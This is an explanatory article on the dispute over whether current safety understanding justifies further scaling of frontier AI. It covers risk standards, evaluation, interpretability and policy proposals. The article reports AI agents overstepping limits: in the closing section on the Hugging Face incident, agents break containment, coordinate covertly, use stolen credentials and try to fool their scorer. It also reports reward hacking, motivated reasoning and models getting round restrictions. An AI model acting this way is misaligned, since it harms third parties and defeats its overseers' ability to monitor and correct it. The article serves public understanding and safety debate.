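# Whether current safety understanding justifies further scaling of frontier AI: the dispute between developers and their critics

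## Background: what is being scaled, and who disagrees

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each new generation owes much of its gain to capability scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and more training. The same companies also pay researchers to understand the models they have built. No earlier industry set up whole divisions for that purpose, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) remarked. The developers admit that they cannot fully control their models because they do not fully understand them.

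The dispute is over whether this partial understanding justifies making the next model more capable, and if so, how quickly. It used to be between companies and outsiders. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive had both argued in print for slowing down, so the dispute is now largely about how much to slow down, on what evidence, and under whose authority.

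### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare each prediction with the token that followed. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 1 gives zero. An algorithm then works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the error, makes that change, and repeats the process many times. Engineers don't enter grammar or chemistry by hand; the parameters tend to pick up whatever helps to predict the text, in a form that nobody chose.

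Reinforcement learning comes next. The pretrained model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a long job on a computer, and a scorer gives each attempt a number. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer, a person, or another model. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In today's reasoning models, that output includes a chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. Companies use the same method to shape conduct, by having a scorer rate whether the model's actions fit a written specification or "constitution". But a score only approximates what the researchers want. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains that if the score misses part of that, a model can do well on the test and still not behave as they expected.

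Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". He compares the study of these systems to neuroscience, because researchers can find small mechanisms inside them but cannot describe how the whole system works in a way that people can fully understand. He also writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that current methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. This is a problem for safety because it is very hard to measure whether a model will keep to its principles in an unfamiliar situation.

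Although models are "grown", engineers steer the process by choosing the network's layout, the data, the scorer and which abilities to improve. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives priority to automated alignment research and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, criticizes this choice in *An Alien Mind* (2026), a commentary that takes its title from the essay. He would rather have models that are better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving themselves, and he blames competition for the opposite priority.

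### Alignment, interpretability and evaluation

If a user asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, the assistant can either repair the program or delete the failing tests. A scorer that only counts failures will reward both equally.

Alignment is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend and follows the principles it was taught. An aligned assistant asked to repair a program either repairs it or reports that it cannot. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the model tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, which is the ability to act reasonably on general principles when the instructions are unclear or the setting is new or hostile. When he speaks of the long-term problem, he means value alignment, and he wants it to hold whether or not the model believes that people are watching. Before a company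 trains a larger model, then, alignment research should establish whether the planned training will produce behavior that carries over to situations the training did not cover.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. To study the coding assistant, a researcher would record the numbers passing through its network as it works, look for a pattern that appears when it is about to tamper with the tests, and suppress that pattern to see whether the tampering stops. Goodfire, an interpretability firm, agreed in November 2026 to analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The question for interpretability is whether researchers examining a model's computations would notice that it had acquired an aim its outputs did not show.

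An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Here, testers might give the assistant several hundred broken programs, some of them impossible to fix, and count how often it cheats. Evaluations should establish how dangerous the present model's abilities are, whether it misbehaves under conditions close to real use, and how much more capable the next model is likely to be. But a test only measures behaviour in situations the testers thought of. A clean result could mean that the assistant is honest or that it recognised the test. Its behaviour alone may not show which, but interpretability might if it were good enough.

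Apollo Research, another of the outside assessors that OpenAI took on in November, has a list of claims to check that gives an idea of what a company would like to be able to assert. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces it. "Subversion" here means a model covertly working against its developers:

- training did not incentivise subversion;
- strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke it do not bring it out;
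- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

All of these claims concern existing models. When a company decides whether to train a larger one, the evidence has to come from a smaller predecessor or an early stage of the same run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it is hard to make arguments about AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Much of the dispute over present understanding is about how far one can extrapolate from it.

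### Training, using and releasing a model

People who ask whether a company should "go ahead" with a model often treat three separate decisions as one. OpenAI wrote in a September 2026 post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that people there still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Deployment can be internal or external.

Training a larger model creates its capabilities. Risk begins during training, because reinforcement learning gives the model tools and lets it act. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's main protection at this stage is to contain models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without free access to the outside. Containment failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

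The next stage is use inside the company, which outsiders see little of. OpenAI's staff can give an internal model access to the wider internet, Slack, the code base and internal infrastructure. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays OpenAI's view that risk rises at this stage, so the company relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. Internal use also contributes to scaling, because a model that helps staff with AI research helps build its successor, even if it is never released to customers.

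Release exposes the model to a great many strangers, and misuse becomes a much larger part of the problem.

The proposals apply to different decisions. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a check on release in July 2026, under which companies would share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Lifland (2026) supports these assessments in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. He also supports giving government the power to block training and internal use, though he expects contested judgement calls, "given the current state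 of the science of risk assessment".

In late November, more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions told Axios, in a report that Exame relayed, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become both more capable and harder to control. The options under debate included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of even more advanced ones. Keeping a model in-house solves most of the problem for someone who mainly fears misuse, but much less of it for someone who fears losing control of the model. Anthropic told Axios that doing so does not eliminate the risk. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week earlier.

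### From "pause" to "pace"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories kept training. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI that same year.

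Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks the idea of slowing down for six months "made little sense" in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are a gold mine for such research. This is a good argument about laboratory work, but a weaker one about regulation and public debate, because lawmakers, auditors and the public could have used the time whatever the models were like. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

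Industry leaders spoke more favourably of slowing AI development during 2026. In January Hassabis, asked about shortages of memory chips and other limits on growth, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". In July he raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown if testing uncovered major risks. That month more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to press coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

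The word "pace" was chosen carefully. Daniel Eth, a writer on AI safety quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, explained that a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless one can turn it off. People still define the word differently. For Amodei, it means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. A company with excellent safeguards could meet that definition and hardly slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created within a jurisdiction.

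Pachocki's essay appeared on 6 September and Amodei's later that month. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He followed with an outline for legislation in November. Exame reports that on 22 November Pachocki argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable means of controlling them exist.

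### The positions in late 2026

Pachocki's central claim is that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". That wording does not rule out continuing at the pace of September 2026 for some time, and he gives no date or measurement that would end it. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until the industry has shared safety bars, and he wants those bars to become mandatory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. But he also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier.

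Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they cannot. He thinks the risk can never be zero, but that the right choices can make it very small and that a careful company at the frontier can lead others to be careful too. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he grants that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

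Google DeepMind's leaders hold views close to Amodei's. Hassabis said that Amodei's first essay points to the right path, with details still to settle, according to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg told the Financial Times that capability must not run ahead of safety and that Amodei's proposal is worth considering, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reported. The same article describes an essay by two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who set a more specific condition. They write that the industry can keep building more capable models provided that developers design them to keep their reasoning transparent. They found a worrying decline in this transparency in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model. Infobae also counts Musk among the leaders who have warned against accelerating AI without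 controls, though his warning does not commit xAI, which he founded, to any particular limit.

The AI Futures Project thinks that all of this falls well short. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how much time is needed. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement.

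The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued for halting the race to superhuman AI, puts the odds of disaster much higher. Its president, Nate Soares, complained that Hassabis says "experts disagree" without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. He also objected that a standards body comes with no plan for what to do once it finds a dangerous model. This is slightly unfair to Hassabis, who did mention a slowdown as a possibility. Mowshowitz collects these replies in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Informed people would not differ by a factor of ten if the field's measurements could settle the question.

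Mowshowitz disputes that good practice is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. He denies that this will remain true, and says that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it. If Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate", as he believes, then a race to the top mostly adds another competitor to the race towards superhuman AI.

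Some critics distrust the case for slowing down at all. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, the charge that a company seeks rules that favor it over its rivals. Quartz read one of his earlier essays as a "positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. Anthropic may have such a motive, but that does not show that its warnings are false. The evidence itself gives stronger grounds for doubt. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. His alarm rests on a projection that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Someone could accept every fact about the incident and still reject that projection.

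California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cited 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control.

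## What it would take to justify further scaling

Even if a court accepted all 80 of Bonta's incidents, whether a company should train its next model would still depend on how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove what. The parties to the dispute apply four different standards, often without saying which.

### Four standards

An absolute limit is a level of risk that no developer may exceed, whatever the benefits and whatever its rivals do. A marginal standard is based only on marginal risk, which is the risk a developer adds or removes compared with what would happen if it did not act. A company can therefore meet this standard while the world is in great danger, provided the danger would be at least as great without it. Some people instead weigh expected benefits against expected harms, which can permit a large risk for a large enough gain. Others demand that the developer prove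 a system is safe enough before going ahead, so the quality of the evidence matters as well as the level of risk. A best guess of 0.5% would satisfy a 1% limit, but if it rested on almost no evidence, it would not satisfy someone who wants proof.

All four appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, which ties levels of capability to required safeguards. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to bringing its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the total risk depends on all developers and that if a careful one paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Its current unilateral commitments are closer to the marginal standard. It also aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh the harms, and it publishes Risk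 Reports explaining whether it thinks they do.

Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole. It says every frontier developer should make "a strong argument" that, for example, its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and that third parties should judge whether the argument is good enough. The aim is to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", which is an absolute limit without a number. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk, so readers should at least be able to see the gap. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the key aim is to be candid about models that are dangerous in absolute terms but add little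 danger because rivals' models are just as dangerous.

Amodei moves between the standards too. In his November essay he rejects the idea that building AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. His goal of a very small, though never zero, risk sounds like an absolute limit. But his case for Anthropic's existence rests on marginal risk, since he claims that the company can lower the overall risk compared with a world without it. He also promises to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That promise would let a company carry on if it didn't know whether anybody could.

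OpenAI's framework also has a marginal element. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company wrote in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Pachocki proposes a stricter standard. According to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*, which summarises his essay, he would make scaling conditional on sufficient evidence of safety and have developers pause when they cannot show that the risks are under control.

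In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, MIRI's president, told Mounk that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. For someone who believes this, almost every standard would rule out building superintelligence, because it would exceed any sensible limit on risk, nobody could prove it safe, and few benefits would outweigh the expected loss. Only the marginal standard could still allow a developer to continue, on the ground that someone else would build it anyway.

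### An invented example

Suppose everyone involved agrees that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer continues scaling, 15% if it alone stops, and 3% if all developers slow down. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them.

Under the marginal standard, the developer should continue because its presence lowers the risk by five percentage points. All three outcomes exceed a 1% limit, including the one in which the developer stops, so the limit can't be used to choose among them. A defender of the limit could answer that a company is responsible for the danger it creates itself and should stop even if others then create more. Someone who cares only about the outcome will find that perverse. A government with authority over every developer can apply a limit more easily, since it can keep slowing all of them until the risk falls below 1%.

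Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *D* the harm from everyone slowing down, such as cures that arrive later. If a general slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, it is better than continuing when 0.03*L* + *D* < 0.10*L*, or *D* < 0.07*L*. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, 0.07*L* is more than half a billion lives. An optimist about medicine might think that a long delay would do that much harm. Someone who also counts future generations will put *L* far higher and favour slowing down.

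Someone who demands proof would ask what supports the 10%. If the developer could not show that the true figure is low, they would not allow it to proceed, even if the figure was in fact tiny.

But a company can't choose a general slowdown by itself; it can only try to bring one about. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and suppose that if it fails, the company will have stopped alone. The expected risk is then 0.03*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*), or 0.15 − 0.12*p*. This is below 0.10 only if *p* is greater than 5/12, or about 42%. With a 30% chance of success, the attempt raises the risk to 11.4%, and with a 60% chance, it lowers it to 7.8%. So two people who agree on all three original figures and want only to minimise the risk can still reach opposite decisions because one is more hopeful about diplomacy.

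If the developer keeps working while it negotiates, and slows down only when the others do, then failed negotiations leave the risk at 10% and any chance of success is an improvement. Anthropic's policy contains commitments of this kind, which apply when the company can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. But an offer to slow down later may persuade rivals less than actually slowing down, which is partly why Lifland wants the United States to pause first.

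People also disagree about the figures, and the 15% is the most doubtful. It is a developer's own estimate of how much worse the world would be without that developer. No experiment can check it, and the developer has an obvious interest in the answer. If the risk would fall to 8% if the developer stopped on its own, because rivals would feel less pressure to hurry, the marginal standard would require it to stop.

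### Numerical limits

Developers have published very little that corresponds to the 1% in the example. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, another GovAI publication, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for instance by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. GovAI considers risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate.

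Developers mostly use capability thresholds. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a two-step procedure. First the company checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company decides whether its safeguards make further training or deployment "acceptable". Without a numerical limit on risk, it is hard to say how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting some catastrophic act, and that every attempt that gets past the safeguards succeeds. To keep the risk of catastrophe within a 1% limit, the safeguards must stop at least nine attempts in ten.

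Reviewers have repeatedly criticized how developers define their risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was still urging Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that thresholds also differ so much between companies that outsiders struggle to check or compare them.

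Anthropic's current policy includes some numerical thresholds, but they measure capability. For example, the policy counts AI research as automated when Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another trigger is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. The recommendations to industry set no figure for the chance of catastrophe and call for a strong argument instead.

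The company's explanation is that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. That is a fair reason to distrust a precise figure, but a poor reason to publish no estimate at all. MIRI, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, invites any laboratory that thinks the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to publish its estimate for others to criticise. A company that judges a risk acceptable must have at least a rough idea of its size. Publishing a rough range would let outsiders see whether they disagree with the company about the danger or about how much danger to accept.

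### Who has to prove what

Many critics of the developers point to industries in which makers must show that their products are safe. The Food and Drug Administration generally requires studies of a medicine's benefits and side effects before approving it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses probabilistic risk assessment to quantify what could go wrong at a reactor. Rodriguez uses the analogy of a skyscraper, whose builder should prove it safe before adding floors and stop if engineers find a crack in the foundations. Amodei accepted part of the comparison in June 2026. According to a summary by ypyl (2026), *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, he proposed compulsory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

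Comparing frontier AI to drugs supports different rules than comparing it to nuclear reactors. A drug company can make and study a compound in its own laboratory long before it applies to sell it, whereas a utility needs a permit before it builds a reactor. The drug comparison suits people who mainly fear misuse, while the reactor is the closer parallel for those who fear losing control of a model before release.

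AI does not fit the model of either nuclear risk assessment or drug trials well. Holden Karnofsky, who has since helped to revise Anthropic's policy, explained why in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Nuclear risk assessment deals with a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity, and drug trials measure indicators that researchers chose beforehand. The possible harms from AI are much broader and vaguer, and most of the worry is about future systems, for which there are no accident statistics. This explains why AI developers can't offer the kind of proof that an aircraft maker can, but it doesn't show that they should be excused from offering it. A critic can reply that nobody would let an aircraft fly if its makers could not list the ways it might fail.

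Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one by one is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If no available evidence could prove a model safe, demanding proof amounts to a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar accept that consequence, and their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

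The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the burden of proof can matter. According to Rodriguez, safety testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator who required proof of safety would have had to block the release, while one who needed evidence of danger would have had no grounds to intervene.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a powerful technology of a familiar kind and argue that, if that view is right, drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. Narayanan did tell Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people research them, but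 he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan set out three things that raise the bar for a restriction:

- it acts on anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of making law.

The case for a restriction must be stronger still if something less restrictive would work. People who argue this favour resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic biology orders, which helps wherever an attack comes from. They also point to the harm done by mistaken precaution. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations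 undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

This argument is strong against limits on release, which penalise a developer for what other people might do with its models, but weaker against limits on training. OpenAI itself ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a restriction on training would fall on the company responsible, and Congress could impose it by ordinary statute. Such a law would be extraordinary on only one of the three counts: the catastrophe it guards against has not happened, and the harm so far has been small.

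Whether it is safe to wait for better evidence depends on how fast AI is changing. If its effects take decades, waiting carries little risk. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, guessed that perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress was due to AI itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cautions that this finding rests on data that are not public, and also cites sceptics who see diminishing returns. After the METR report, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #194*). Anyone who takes that forecast seriously will not want to wait for a demonstrated catastrophe.

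Amodei was closer to the sceptics at the start of the year. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that much more significant government action would need stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed in January, and asked for limited rules in the meantime. The Frontier Act, introduced in July and now before Congress, has a similar test. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A danger that is serious but uncertain, or a year away, might never qualify. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, has pointed out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted contained a comparable restriction.

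### Improving by trial and revision

Karnofsky argued in 2024 that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop, as it had in other industries. He thought it unrealistic to halt AI until then and reckless to leave it unrestricted. He suggested that companies treat risk management the way they treat products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it. The early version would consist of if-then commitments, under which a company that finds a specified capability in a model must delay unless it has specified safeguards in place. He admitted that such commitments would be vague and poorly justified, but he thought critics should focus more on how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they eventually resolved the open questions.

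One objection to developing AI by trial and error is that withdrawing a bad version and shipping a better one, as software companies do, is no use if the first serious failure is irreversible. Mowshowitz raises another in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a July 2026 piece about an unreleased OpenAI model that had got round its restrictions to finish its tasks. He writes that trial and error works if a company uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a company that patches the marginal issue over and over is "sitting on a time bomb". He praises OpenAI for taking the model offline and building new safeguards, but does not accept that catching ever more capable models in the act could be a long-term solution.

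Anthropic issued five versions of its frontier safety policy between February and July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies, up from one in September 2023. Companies also slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because of Astra's hacking ability, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

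But the most important revision of the year removed a safeguard, Anthropic's commitment to pause. In the discussion of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky said that he had always thought of the original policy as a "v1" and that a completely new kind of framework should be expected to change dramatically. His earlier writing had also suggested escape clauses for the case where a less careful rival was close to building something more capable. His critics replied that people had expected the safeguards to change, but not the if-then commitments to disappear. One said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as binding the company to a mast. The critics have the stronger argument. A company that can rewrite its own limits is most tempted to do so when one of them is about to constrain it, and counting revisions will not show whether it has done so.

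There has been less progress on the open questions than on the paperwork. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month that the company reported on its misaligned internal model. This looks more like the repeated patching Mowshowitz describes than a problem found and fixed. In October David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's safety report, resigned from OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. He left because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough, and he doubted that new rules would help much unless their culture also changed.

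## Whether trained values hold in new situations

When a company corrects a fault in a model, the correction needs to hold in situations nobody has tested. That depends on generalisation, the way behaviour learned in training extends to situations unlike those in training. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, and admits that the field has no satisfactory theory of it and probably won't find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Meanwhile, the situations models face are growing less like those in training, because people give more capable models longer and less familiar work, often alongside other AIs.

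### Following instructions and holding principles

The difference between Pachocki's goal alignment and his value alignment matters when instructions don't cover a situation. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. Goal alignment includes searching the fares and inferring that the person would rather not change planes three times to save four euros. Value alignment would stop the assistant from using a stranger's discount code it found in a shared folder, even though the code would serve the goal and nobody had told the assistant anything about codes.

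Pachocki grants that the boundary between following instructions and holding principles is blurry, since a model that really cares about a goal has to infer the intentions and values behind it. But companies have different incentives to work on the two. Customers notice within minutes when an assistant ignores instructions, and the developer loses business until it fixes the problem. A weakness in the model's principles can stay hidden until a situation exposes it. So steady improvement in how well models follow instructions is weak evidence that their principles will hold.

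### Two ways to train conduct

Pachocki describes two main methods. The first is reinforcement learning that scores conduct as well as task performance. A scorer, usually another AI, checks the conduct in each attempt against the company's specification or constitution. Training then strengthens whatever earns a high combined score.

Training can strengthen cheating even when the written rules forbid it. Suppose that cheating on an impossible task earns 1 point, honestly giving up earns 0, and the conduct scorer subtracts 2 points whenever it detects cheating. If it detects cheating a fraction *q* of the time, cheating earns 1 − 2*q* points on average, so training favors cheating over giving up whenever *q* is below one half. With a penalty of 10 points, cheating scores worse than giving up if the scorer detects more than one cheat in ten. But no penalty works against a kind of cheating that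 the scorer never detects.

Pachocki identifies roughly this weakness. He says the method can be very effective in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training oversight covered and how the model generalizes from them.

The second method uses what the model learned in pretraining. Its training text includes the words of conscientious engineers, swindlers and many fictional robots, and a model that predicts such text well can imitate any of them. Developers can add documents written to encourage good conduct, or train the model to behave consistently like the better characters it can already imitate. The appeal is that a model that consistently behaves like a conscientious engineer may do the right thing even in a case that no rule mentions.

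Pachocki objects that such a character may not last through further training. If a company starts with a model that has generally good habits of thought and heavily rewards it for reaching very hard objectives, the model can learn motivated reasoning. Its thoughts still sound principled, but it adjusts them to permit whatever reaches the objective. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

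OpenAI invests in both methods and in mixtures of them. But heavy reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks creates more situations for a conduct scorer to miss, and it applies the kind of pressure that Pachocki says can bend a good character. Companies rely on this training for much of their models' recent gain in ability.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep every agent isolated from the others. It did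 not realise how many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and got deep enough into the company's systems to copy private code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to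 release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weaknesses. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work, see how they had got the flags and disqualify them. They hoped that Hugging Face held clues to how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators concluded that this motive mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. The investigators had an AI label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, and it labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, though nobody had time to check the labels closely. OpenAI had never built the check that the agents feared, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

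The agents did keep some limits. One had gained access to somebody's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the message board first, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another had a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to use the key on ethical grounds, but went on using its other stolen credentials.

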